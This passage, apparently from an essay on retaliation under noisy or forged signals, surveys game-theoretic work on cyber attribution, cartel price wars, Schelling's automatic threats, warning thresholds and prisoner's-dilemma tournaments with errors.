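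The players can't make up for this by forgiving more, because forged signals, like accidental errors, reduce how much a player can safely forgive. The limit becomes 1 − 2/(3 − 2s), which is 29% of defections when the forger reaches a tenth of cooperative moves, 20% at a quarter and zero at a half. The two bottom rows of the table therefore describe players who stick to their rule although each would gain by defecting. Programs might do that, but self-interested people probably wouldn't.

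### Choosing a scapegoat

With only two players, each knows whom to blame, but with several possible attackers the victim must also work out which of them did it, and a forger can choose which of them gets blamed. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem with cyberattacks in mind.

The model has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. After that attacker decides whether to take it, the defender receives a signal that may suggest nothing has happened or may point more or less clearly to one of the attackers. The defender can suspect the wrong attacker, as well as raise false alarms and miss real attacks.

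An attacker gains x by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y by punishing the guilty party and loses 1 − y by punishing an innocent one, so it does best to retaliate against a suspect whose probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 1/4, the defender has to be more than 75% sure. An attacker does best to attack if x is greater than the resulting increase in its chance of suffering retaliation.

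A tit-for-tat responder treats each signal as true, but this defender also considers how likely each suspect was to attack. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every alarm and suspects the others less. The defender then retaliates less against the others, so they can attack more safely and do so more often. MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* quotes Wolitzky's example of a country whose first instinct after every cyberattack is to retaliate against Russia and China, which lets North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

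Baliga and colleagues proved that the model has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies in which each party responds as well as it can to the rest. The feedback therefore doesn't escalate without limit, nor does it allow both a peaceful and a violent outcome, as standard models of crime waves do. This is because suspicion depends on how often the attackers attack relative to one another. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before, and none would have gained any cover.

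In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate the others. It tends to imitate attackers who are aggressive or easy to copy, as one would expect, but also those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. A signal pointing to such an attacker is convincing, so it draws suspicion away from the imitator. American authorities concluded that Russian military intelligence had used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its earlier attack on Sony Pictures.

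### Better detection can backfire

Baliga and colleagues asked which improvements in a defender's detection discourage attacks, assuming that attackers know how good that detection is. Reducing false alarms always helps, because each remaining alarm is better evidence of guilt. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender correctly identifies who launched the newly detected ones, or if its ability to tell attackers apart stays the same.

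A stranger result is that a defender does better to miss an attack than to detect it but be too unsure of its source to retaliate, because unsolved attacks weaken the evidence against everyone else. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for break-ins to military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. If the United States had never detected attacks by such hackers, it could have recognised a real Iraqi attack more easily.

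An invented example shows how better detection can do harm. Iran faces two possible attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran misses a third of all attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, while half of the Saudi ones look Saudi and half look Israeli. A Saudi-looking attack is therefore certainly Saudi, and an Israeli-looking one is 76% likely to be Israeli, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

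Now Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. The probability that a Saudi-looking attack is really Saudi drops from 100% to 38%, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. With these extra attacks, the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is really Israeli falls to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating after those as well. Israel and Saudi Arabia now attack whenever they can and Iran never retaliates, even though it misses fewer attacks than before.

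Seeking more certainty can backfire too, even with a single suspect. In another example, American analysts can recognise North Korean attacks only by the servers they come from, and some false alarms look the same. North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of the alarms. The analysts then discover code that only North Korea uses, which they find in a quarter of its attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find it. But an alarm without the code now looks more like a false one, so the United States retaliates after only a third of those. North Korea responds by attacking at a third of its opportunities.

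MIT News describes the danger of too much certainty as lashing out at some states while others continue to attack. This example has no other states, and the harm comes from retaliating too little after the unclear signals.

### Retaliation decided in advance

Anyone who installs an automated responder decides how to retaliate before any attack happens, much like anyone who writes a military doctrine telling commanders when to strike. Baliga and colleagues found that a defender who can commit in advance does better than one who decides after an attack. The latter will retaliate too little, because retaliation can no longer prevent the attack. With the best commitment, no attacker attacks more often than it would without one, and the defender retaliates more after at least some signals.

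It may also retaliate less after other signals. In one example, an ambiguous signal is equally common whether or not there has been an attack, while a clear signal is three times as common after an attack. Without commitment, the attacker attacks at every opportunity, and the defender retaliates half the time after either signal. The best commitment is to retaliate 75% of the time after the clear signal and never after the ambiguous one. The attacker then attacks at only half its opportunities, when it has a lot to gain. (The paper's figure of a quarter is right only if one also counts the times when the attacker had no opportunity.) With fewer attacks, the chance that an ambiguous signal follows an attack falls from 50% to 25%.

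This is a reason not to program a responder to treat every doubtful signal as an attack. Baliga and colleagues raise the same objection to Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. They also argue that a defender should direct its extra threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. An attacker is easy to deter if its attacks are easy to trace, or if slightly more punishment would change its mind.

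A threat can deter attackers only if they know about it, but publicizing it doesn't always reduce attacks. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a defender who can advertise its ability to retaliate but can't reliably identify attackers. In some equilibria the advertising deters attacks, but in another the defender benefits by luring the attacker into attacking more.

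Baliga and colleagues also found that acquiring a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, while acquiring a milder one can weaken it, because a defender unsure who attacked will be tempted to use the milder one. This seems to contradict Axelrod's advice to return slightly less than one received, but the model can't show the feuds he wanted to prevent, because nobody in it hits back at the defender. Baliga and colleagues suggest that if everyone could both attack and retaliate, a country that wrongly blamed a bystander would hit it, and the bystander might hit back and widen the conflict. If the bystander couldn't tell who had hit it, however, it might do nothing, which would keep the conflict from spreading.

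### When to let an attack pass

Even a victim who knows who attacked may do better to keep quiet. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, a group that included Axelrod, modelled a victim deciding whether to blame a suspect publicly, with or without a counterattack. Blame hurts a vulnerable attacker and benefits the victim. If the attacker isn't vulnerable, perhaps because it has nothing comparable to lose, the victim only looks weak. A victim who can't tell which is the case should blame the suspect if the probability that it is vulnerable is greater than

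(cost of failed blame − cost of doing nothing) / (gain from successful blame + cost of failed blame)

Suppose the victim's payoff is −4 for failed blame, −1 for doing nothing and 2 for successful blame. Blaming someone is then better than doing nothing only if it has more than a 50% chance of success. If public anger lowers the payoff for doing nothing to −3, the threshold falls to 17%. A forger who can stir up that anger can therefore succeed with a less convincing forgery.

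According to Edwards and colleagues, this kind of reasoning explains why Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but it had no good way to hurt Israel, and accusing Israel without responding would have damaged Syria's reputation.

Edwards and colleagues are more sceptical than Baliga and colleagues about the value of attribution. They conclude that a victim rarely gains by improving its ability to identify attackers, because being identified doesn't deter an attacker who has nothing to fear from blame. A smaller gain from attacking or a larger loss from being blamed would deter attackers. Edwards and colleagues do think peace would be more stable if both sides could identify attackers well, because a side that can't may expect to be attacked and strike first.

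The model also shows that a third party can start a feud with one forged attack if A and B each calculate that hitting back is the better choice. B wrongly blames A for the attack and hits back, and A then faces the same choice that B did.

### People who want others to fight

Some third parties have a strong interest in such a feud. In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter (2002) studied extremists who use violence to wreck peace talks between more moderate groups. They argue that the extremists exploit each side's uncertainty about whether it can trust the other. Using a game-theoretic model and the Israeli–Palestinian case, they concluded that the violence is most likely to succeed when the side under attack believes that the other side's moderates are strong, because their failure to stop the extremists then looks like bad faith rather than inability.

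The violence in these cases is real, but it gives a false impression of the moderates. A tit-for-tat responder that counted any attack from the other side as defection would retaliate whether the moderates were strong or weak.

Holding moderates responsible can sometimes restrain extremists. In 2008, after Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel warned that it would hold Hamas, which governed the territory, accountable for every attack. Edwards and colleagues consider the threat credible and add that Hamas usually did restrain the group. But under the same policy, anyone who fires a rocket from Gaza can provoke retaliation against Hamas.

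Terrorists may also want retaliation against their own side. In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), Kydd and Walter describe how terrorists try to provoke a government into a harsh response that harms civilians and turns them into recruits. Kydd and Walter think this was probably part of al-Qaida's purpose on 11 September 2001, and they advise governments to target any retaliation precisely. Provocation can work without forgery if the victim's response is predictable, and a fixed retaliation rule makes it highly predictable.

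The nuclear version of the problem is catalytic war, in which a third party sets two nuclear powers against each other. *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018) traces the idea to American strategists in the 1950s, who feared that a small nuclear state, meaning China, could start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and emerge the least damaged. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) formalized the idea mathematically. The worry soon faded because either superpower could have devastated the instigator, although that threat deters only an instigator who expects to be found out. According to Hayes, the worry returned when the Soviet Union collapsed and more states acquired nuclear weapons.

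Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that a third party no longer needs a bomb to trigger a nuclear war between two other states, because false information might be enough. The closest case, described in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, happened in 2016. A website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the report as fiction.

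The case shows that a forged report can draw a nuclear warning from a minister, and that a simple denial can be enough to correct it. No catalytic war has ever happened, and the Modern War Institute article presents its routes to one as fiction. It describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", which convinces each of two states that the other is responsible, as if the tenant had fooled both microphones on the same evening.

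### What authentication removes and what it leaves

Authentication lets the receiver of a message check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. Suppose each neighbour's stereo sends the other flat a nightly report of how loudly it played. The neighbours have agreed on a secret key, a long number that nobody else knows. The stereo uses the key to calculate a short code from the report and the date, then sends all three together: the report, the date and the code. The receiving device repeats the calculation and rejects the report if the codes differ. Without the key, the tenant can't produce a valid report of a loud evening that never happened. Replaying a genuine report from last week won't work either, because it carries the wrong date.

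This stops outsiders from forging reports, but a neighbour could still play loudly and send a valid report of a quiet evening. A tamper-proof meter wired to each stereo would prevent that, and it would not pick up the tenant's loudspeaker. Adding a code to the microphone's readings would not solve the loudspeaker problem, because the code would prove only which microphone made the reading, not what made the noise.

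Even a sealed meter can't be used to identify who caused the signal it measures. Edwards and colleagues point out that tracing a cyberattack to a country, or even to a military base, doesn't settle whether that country's government ordered the attack. Estonia at first blamed Russia for a large attack on its internet infrastructure in 2007. Russia denied responsibility, and the person eventually fined was an ethnic Russian citizen of Estonia.

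A valid code also does not show that the sender is sincere. Kydd and Walter note that Mikhail Gorbachev could not reassure the West by declaring peaceful intent, because earlier Soviet leaders had made similar declarations. Nobody doubted that the declarations came from him. Western opinion changed only after arms reductions, such as those in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

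A tenant who can't forge a report may still be able to block it, so the receiving device needs a rule for missing reports. If the device counts them as defections, the tenant can trigger retaliation by cutting a cable, which is easier than forging a report. The Modern War Institute article lists better authentication codes among its remedies for catalytic escalation, but says that no combination of technical measures can remove the danger.

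The benefit of authentication also depends on how the players respond to signals. Suppose authentication reduces the share of cooperative moves that a forger can make look like defections from 50% to 1%. Two players who forgive a third of defections will then cooperate on 98% of moves instead of 50%. For two plain tit-for-tat players, authentication only delays the end of cooperation, because two well-timed forgeries are still enough to end it for good.

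## Can it be right to retaliate on a doubtful signal?

There are serious arguments for retaliating on a doubtful signal, although nearly everything so far has counted against it. One of them, from the economics of cartels, applies even when every player knows that nobody has cheated.

### A cartel in which nobody cheats

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that sell the same product and agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm would gain by secretly producing more. No firm can see what the others produce, but all can see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces and also if demand is weak.

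The firms agree on a trigger price and keep output low while the market price stays above it. If the price drops below it, they all produce as much as they would without a cartel. This price war lasts a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime, and then the firms restrict output again.

A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium the expected loss from that extra risk cancels the gain, so no firm cheats. Every firm can work this out, so when the price falls they all know that weak demand caused it. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and they would all begin to do it. A firm would not gain by staying out of the price war alone, because the others will raise their output whatever it does.

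In this model price wars hold a cartel together, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that it was falling apart. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s worked this way. With figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

The two neighbours could copy the arrangement by putting one meter on the landing, where both can read it. After a loud reading, both play loudly for L evenings, ignoring the meter, and then both go back to playing quietly. Suppose the meter gives a false alarm on 5% of evenings when both play quietly (α) and misses half of the evenings when one of them cheats (β). In a long game with the usual payoffs, an honest neighbour averages 1 + 2/(1 + αL) points, and one who cheats at every opportunity averages 1 + 4/(1 + (1 − β)L). Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long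 as

(1 − β − 2α) · L ≥ 1

With these error rates, L has to be at least 2.5, so the punishment must last three evenings. Honest neighbours then average 2.74 points and a cheat 2.60. If the neighbours ignored the meter, a cheat would get 5 points every evening.

The punishment can be this short because the neighbours are patient. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) gives the general condition for deterring a seller who is certain to be caught, which is that the gain from cheating must not exceed the discounted profits lost during the punishment. It leaves out false alarms, and without them harsh punishment has no downside. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) considers two sellers who permanently abandon their high price once they detect an undercut. They may miss an undercut but never detect one that didn't happen, so honest sellers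 are never punished. If false alarms were possible, one would eventually end the cooperation, which is why Green and Porter's price wars have to be temporary.

### How doubtful is too doubtful?

Green and Porter's argument shows that players must punish often enough to deter cheating, but they need not punish every time. If each punishment lasts three evenings, the neighbours could ignore one loud reading in six, provided they both ignore the same ones.

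The condition also implies that punishing a signal adds to deterrence only if the signal is more than twice as common after cheating as after honest play. Suppose the meter also has an amber light, which comes on during 20% of honest evenings and 30% of evenings when somebody cheats. Punishing amber as well would raise the detection rate from 50% to 80%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 25%. The punishment would then have to last four evenings instead of three, and honest neighbours would average 2 points instead of 2.74. Punishing amber weakens deterrence because neighbours who are often punished for nothing have less to lose by cheating.

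Large groups have the same difficulty with every signal. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) uses Green and Porter's market to show that collusion may be impossible among many firms. The price depends on average output, which one firm in a thousand barely changes. Likewise, one loud stereo in a large block of flats would hardly affect the noise reading on the landing.

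### Why tit for tat can't run this arrangement

If both neighbours copied the landing meter's last reading, a false alarm would make both play loudly, the meter would register the noise, and they would play loudly again. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, explain that a rule based only on the last period cannot track how long a punishment has lasted, so it cannot determine when to end it.

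Two programs learned by trial and error in a version of Green and Porter's market, remembering only the last price. Weak demand set off price wars between them just as cheating did. The further the price had fallen, the more they produced in the next period, but each reaction was milder than the one before (a gain below 1), so the price war faded out. The programs captured 76% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought, compared with 80% when they could see each other's output.

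A shared signal also matters for ending the punishment. Suppose the neighbours go back to their own microphones but keep the three-evening rule. A's microphone wrongly registers B's quiet Monday as loud, and both microphones are accurate from then on.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon | Tue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | quiet | loud | loud | loud | quiet | loud | loud | loud | quiet |
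| B | quiet | quiet | loud | loud | loud | quiet | loud | loud | loud |

B's punishment begins a day after A's and so ends a day later. When A goes back to playing quietly on Friday, B is still playing loudly, and A takes this as a new offence. The pattern repeats every four evenings, and each neighbour averages 1.75 points, less than the 2.5 from alternating retaliation.

Private signals also undermine the reason for punishing. A knows that B has no motive to cheat, so the reading is probably false. With the landing meter, A would play loudly anyway, because B has seen the same reading and is about to play loudly too. With separate microphones, B has noticed nothing, so B would mistake a loud evening from A for cheating and punish it. A punishment harsh enough to stop A from cheating is therefore also harsh enough to stop A from retaliating. But if neither neighbour retaliates, cheating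 goes unpunished. A program that follows its rule regardless avoids this dilemma but produces the feud in the table.

Kandori, in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, likewise traces the difficulty of such games to the players' lack of common information. Sugaya (2012) proved that cooperation can survive in almost any repeated game with private signals if the signals are varied enough, but the proof doesn't show that any particular simple rule will sustain it. For signals that are almost public, Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, found that players can always stay coordinated if their behaviour depends only on a limited number of recent signals. But coordinated players don't necessarily cooperate, since two tit-for-tat players in a feud are perfectly coordinated, each defecting exactly when the other expects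 it. The neighbours would do better to compare their readings every evening and act only on a result they both accept.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Nuclear strategists had a different reason for wanting retaliation to be automatic. Hitting back after an attack may only make things worse for the victim, and an attacker who expects the victim to realise this has little to fear. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that such a threat becomes credible when whoever makes it would have no choice but to carry it out. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a terrible one seems to do no more harm than a mild one.

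In 1960, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation. In an excerpt reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he described a computer connected to sensors across the United States that would destroy all human life if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions there. Kahn wrote that, "barring such things as coding errors", the machine seemed an ideal deterrent to a direct attack. He rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and leave no chance to intervene. According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. Automation makes retaliation more inexorable and persuasive, but also easier to set off by accident and harder to control.

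Some evidence suggests that automation makes threats more believable. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) presented British members of Parliament and two samples of the public with a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. In all three groups, they found at least some evidence that automated nuclear threats were more credible or effective than other explicit nuclear threats, though the results were somewhat inconsistent. The public, but not the politicians, also thought that automation made accidental use of nuclear weapons more likely. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one increased the public's support for military spending.

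Schelling's own arithmetic shows what accidents do to the argument. Suppose a player threatens a punishment that would hurt both sides. The player gains 1 point if the other side gives in and gets 0 by making no threat. The other side gains 1 point by defying the threat unpunished and gets 0 by giving in. If the punishment happens, the player loses Y and the other side loses X. The player promises to punish defiance with probability π. With probability aπ, the punishment also happens by accident when the other side has done nothing wrong, just as a fiercer watchdog bites more innocent passers-by. The threat both works and is worth making only if

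1/(1 + X) < π < 1/(a(1 + Y))

Suppose X is 9, Y is 99 and a is 2%. The threatened probability of punishing defiance then has to be between 10% and 50%. If punishment is certain, the expected result is −1, which is worse than making no threat. A probability just above 10% deters equally well, and the expected result is about 0.8. Raising the probability further adds accidents without adding deterrence, so the best probability is just high enough to deter. Certain retaliation is better than no threat only when accidents are rare or mild enough, and even then a smaller probability would do better.

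Retaliation can also be certain without being fast. Schelling argued that if each side's forces could survive an attack, neither side would have much reason to strike first or to react quickly to a possible false alarm. He reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* quoted by the blog Isegoria, he observed that a country with vulnerable forces can either react fast and risk starting a war by mistake, or wait and risk losing its means of retaliation.

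A commitment can also specify which signals count. As Baliga and colleagues found, the best one may leave an ambiguous signal unanswered.

### When a missed attack costs far more

The smoke detector is the most familiar case for a low alarm threshold. People put up with false alarms from burnt toast because missing one real fire would be far worse. Nesse (2018) uses this comparison in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why the body reacts to so many harmless things. Suppose an animal uses 100 calories when it flees from a noise, but loses 10,000 if it fails to flee from a lion. If flight gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. Fleeing is still the right choice at that threshold, even though 99 out of 100 flights are false alarms.

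Some automated defences work on the same principle. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* tested a control program that stops using a sensor when an attacker appears to have falsified its readings. In one experiment, wrongly dropping a sensor raised costs by 1 to 4%, while failing to detect false energy readings raised them by 62 to 75%. Lowering the alarm threshold increased false alarms from about 1.5% to 5% of runs, but reduced the energy attack's damage from 9% to 5%.

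A lion doesn't become more dangerous because an antelope ran from a noise, and a dropped sensor doesn't retaliate. A wrongly accused opponent may. Suppose a response costs r, an unanswered attack costs m, and a response to a false alarm provokes a feud that costs K. A response to a real attack stops it and ends the matter. If p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, responding is worthwhile when p · m > r + (1 − p) · K, which means

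p > (r + K)/(m + K)

Suppose a response costs 1, an unanswered attack costs 100, and each blow from a wrongly accused opponent costs 10.

| Blows from a wrongly accused opponent | Cost of the feud (K) | How sure one must be before responding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

In every row, the loss from a missed attack is a hundred times the loss from a response, but the right threshold ranges from 1% to 91% depending on how long the feud lasts. If the opponent forgives quickly, a fairly low threshold is still right. If the opponent plays plain tit for tat and rarely misses a defection, the feud may last for thousands of rounds, and even strong evidence may not justify a response.

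### When each side's caution alarms the other

The calculation treats p as fixed, but a low threshold for retaliation on one side can make the other side more likely to attack. Schelling introduces the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so for fear that the other is about to.

Schelling found that fear of attack does not necessarily lead to more fear. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side knows the chance that the other will attack irrationally or by mistake. If both chances are below 50%, neither side has a reason to strike first, and both know it. If either chance is above 50%, both attack.

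When a false alarm can trigger a real strike, two opposing warning systems can make each other more dangerous. A side that becomes more afraid of attack usually lowers its warning threshold, which causes more false alarms. That puts the other side in greater danger, so it lowers its own threshold. Each side's reaction can be measured as the risk it adds for every point of risk the other adds. As in Richardson's arms race model, the process settles down only if the product of the two reactions is below 1. If each side adds 0.5 percentage points for every point the other adds, an initial increase of 1 point on one side grows to 1.3. If each adds 0.9, it grows to 5.3.

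Schelling concluded that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be safer if both tolerated fewer false alarms. If they had to have identical warning systems and were equally likely to attack deliberately, the best agreement would be to have no warning systems, as long as both preferred peace to a successful surprise attack. One side's gain from surprise is the other's loss, so these cancel out on average, while false alarms harm both. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, since neither side can see how much evidence the other will demand in a crisis. Schelling suggested that the richer side might instead pay to improve the other's warning system.

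### Which alarms to answer at once

Prompt retaliation is easiest to defend when both sides see the same signal, cheating makes that signal much more likely, and they have agreed when the punishment will end. Retaliating on weak evidence also makes sense if the response harms nobody who could hit back, or if a real attack would destroy the means of retaliating. Waiting is better if each side relies on its own sensor, a mistaken reply would start a long feud, and retaliation will still be possible later. The hardest case is a vulnerable nuclear force, because waiting may make retaliation impossible, while a mistaken launch would bring a counterattack.

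Two tit-for-tat players are in a much easier position. A player who waits one round to check a suspicious reading loses 1 point if the partner has become a constant defector. Retaliating against a false alarm loses the player half a point per round for as long as the alternating retaliation lasts, or 50 points if 100 rounds remain and nobody errs again. If these are the only two possibilities, the player should retaliate at once only when it is more than 98% sure that the partner has become a constant defector.

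But a player who always waited would invite a partner to defect every other round, as tit for two tats does. To deter this, the player must sometimes retaliate immediately, even when the signal is probably false. With the usual payoffs and accurate readings, Molander's limit implies retaliating against at least two in three defections, chosen at random so that the partner can't predict which ones will go unpunished.

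## What happened when programs and people played with noise?

Two copies of tit for tat do badly together when errors occur, but in a tournament a program also plays against many other strategies. With errors added, tit for tat has won one well-known tournament and lost others.

| Organiser | Errors | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | Misread moves, symmetric | His own tournament, rerun | Tit for tat came first |
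| Donninger | 10% of moves altered | 21 programs | Tit for tat came sixth |
| Wu and Axelrod | Altered moves, in both directions | Axelrod's tournament, with new variants | Generous and contrite versions of tit for tat did well |
| Herrera and Kydd | 10% of cooperative moves failed, and 10% looked like defections | 9 programs | Don't Look Back in Anger came first; plain tit for tat did not take part |
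| Knight and colleagues | 1% of moves flipped | The 63 programs of Axelrod's second tournament | Tit for tat finished below tenth |

### Why tit for tat could win with errors

In these tournaments, each program plays every other program and a copy of itself, and its score is its average over all these games. In Axelrod's second tournament the copy is one of 63 opponents, so repeated retaliation between the two lowers the program's score only slightly. The score depends much more on whether the other 62 programs forgive.

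A strategy can score much higher against a forgiving opponent. In Herrera and Kydd's tournament, steady cooperation earned 5 points a round and mutual defection earned 2. Contrite tit for tat, which can't cope with misread moves, averaged 2.17 against a copy of itself but 3.87 against the forgiving strategy Don't Look Back in Anger. The forgiving strategy ended the cycles of retaliation and averaged slightly less, 3.55.

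The length of the games matters too. Games in Axelrod's second tournament averaged 151 moves. If each player's moves go wrong 1% of the time, such a game contains about three errors, and tit for tat plays about 50 rounds, a third of the game, before the first one. With Donninger's error rate of 10%, an error occurs in about one round in five, so tit for tat usually plays only a few rounds before the first one.

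The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Donninger's tournament as otherwise similar to Axelrod's. Tit for two tats finished ahead of tit for tat, as expected if forgiveness helps. Two versions of Downing also finished ahead of it. Downing is a program that estimates how strongly its opponent responds to its moves and chooses its next move accordingly. It had ranked near the bottom third in Axelrod's tournaments, which had no errors. A single error changes Downing's estimate little because the estimate is based on many rounds, whereas tit for tat responds only to the latest move. Bendor proved in 1987 that a longer memory has advantages against opponents who make errors.

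The difference between Axelrod's results and those of Knight and colleagues is harder to explain, because both used errors in both directions. Axelrod had programs misread moves, while Knight and colleagues changed the moves themselves, which a program can detect from its own record. Chance may also have played a part. Even without errors, tit for tat won only about 63% of Knight and colleagues' replays, so one rerun with different random numbers could easily have had another winner.

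Otto Borufsen's program had steps for escaping from alternating defections, but it finished behind tit for tat when there were no errors. In the rerun with 1% of moves flipped, it came tenth and beat tit for tat. This shows that the precautions were useful, although they were rarely needed in the original tournament.

Errors also changed how much programs gained by cooperating. The average program's cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated on 61% of its moves, while tit for tat cooperated on 70%, more than the average program, which hurt its score. Knight and colleagues warn that the comparison is a little unfair to the people who wrote the original programs, many of whom would have written more forgiving ones if they had known that moves could go wrong.

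### Larger fields

Knight and colleagues also put the 63 old programs into a field of 272, most of them written since. Without errors, the best old program was Borufsen's, which came sixteenth. The best old program came fifth when 1% of moves were flipped and third when 5% were. Some of the entrants from around 1980 thus seem to have been built for a tournament with more errors than the one they entered.

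*Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) had earlier repeated a large tournament 50,000 times with 5% of moves flipped, and ranked the programs by their median score. DBS came first. Au and Nau designed it for games with errors, and it waits for repeated violations before it changes its model of the opponent. Next came two programs that had learned to play in games with errors, then three that had learned in games without them. DBS came only fifteenth in Knight and colleagues' error-free tournament of 272 programs, where waiting was less useful.

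*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) compared the winners of many tournaments. In tournaments with errors, the winners cooperated less than 35% of the time. Programs that cooperated more tended to rank lower in these tournaments, although they tended to rank higher in ordinary ones.

A program can win a large tournament by exploiting entrants that tolerate it, and errors help hide what it is doing. Two copies of such a program have nobody to exploit, so this result doesn't mean that two programs facing each other should cooperate on a third of their moves. The opponents probably explain much of the gap between 35% here and 61% in Knight and colleagues' rerun, since Axelrod's entrants were unusually cooperative.

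### Which remedy wins depends on the error

Researchers who tested particular remedies mostly found that some kind of forgiveness works, but they disagree about which kind. Bendor, Kramer and Stout ran a tournament in 1991 in which players chose how much to give and could not observe each other's choices directly. Tit for tat did rather poorly, but Herrera and Kydd report that a version that gave more than it had received was quite successful.

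Wu and Axelrod found a generous version of tit for tat highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors, but they preferred contrition once the other players had adapted. According to Herrera and Kydd, contrition had the advantage at error rates above 1% and prevailed when successful rules could spread. Signorino's simulations also favoured contrition, which came to dominate the population under negative noise. Wu and Axelrod judged win-stay, lose-shift "not robust", which is unsurprising because the rule cooperates with a constant defector every other round.

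In all of Wu and Axelrod's games, the errors were in carrying out moves, so both players knew who had defected. When Herrera and Kydd added misread moves, the contrition strategy performed far worse. Their programs played 50 games of 200 rounds against each opponent, with payoffs of 6, 5, 2 and 1. The table gives average points per round for some of the programs.

| Rule | Against its own copy | Against a constant defector | Against a player who alternates |
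|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat | 2.17 | 1.99 | 3.28 |
| Generous tit for tat (g = 5%) | 2.52 | 1.95 | 3.30 |
| Tit for two tats | 3.53 | 1.99 | 2.93 |
| Cooperate After Mutual Punishment | 3.46 | 1.52 | 3.19 |
| Don't Look Back in Anger | 3.89 | 1.67 | 3.08 |
| Always defect | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.71 |

Two contrite players scored barely more than two constant defectors did. Don't Look Back in Anger did best against its own copy, but the tradeoff was that it scored less against constant defectors than tit for two tats did.

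Herrera and Kydd then let the rules compete for 1,000 generations, with each rule's share of the population growing or shrinking according to its score against the current population. They repeated this for every combination of the two error rates from 0% to 15%. Don't Look Back in Anger was the most common rule at the end in 230 of the 256 combinations. Tit for two tats led in 24, mostly where moves seldom failed, and Cooperate After Mutual Punishment led in the remaining two. The leader usually shared the population with the other two forgiving rules.

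This is a strong result for the nine rules in the tournament, but a higher g for generous tit for tat might have changed it. The formula for generous players gives 2.51 points for two players who forgive 5% of defections, close to the 2.52 in the tournament. This calculation adjusts for both kinds of error and for the lower payoff a player received when it misread cooperation. Two players who forgave half of all defections would have earned about 3.97, slightly more than two players using Don't Look Back in Anger. Forgiving half would still have been safe, because with these payoffs and errors a cheat gains only if its partner forgives more than about two thirds of defections.

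The tournament therefore gives good evidence against contrition when moves are misread, but much weaker evidence that the new rule is better than well-chosen generosity. The payoffs, which make defection less tempting than usual, also suit forgiving rules. Payoffs matter in other settings too. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2011 study by Kretz that found that the ranking of rules with short memories changes with the payoffs even without errors.

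### When noise is heavy

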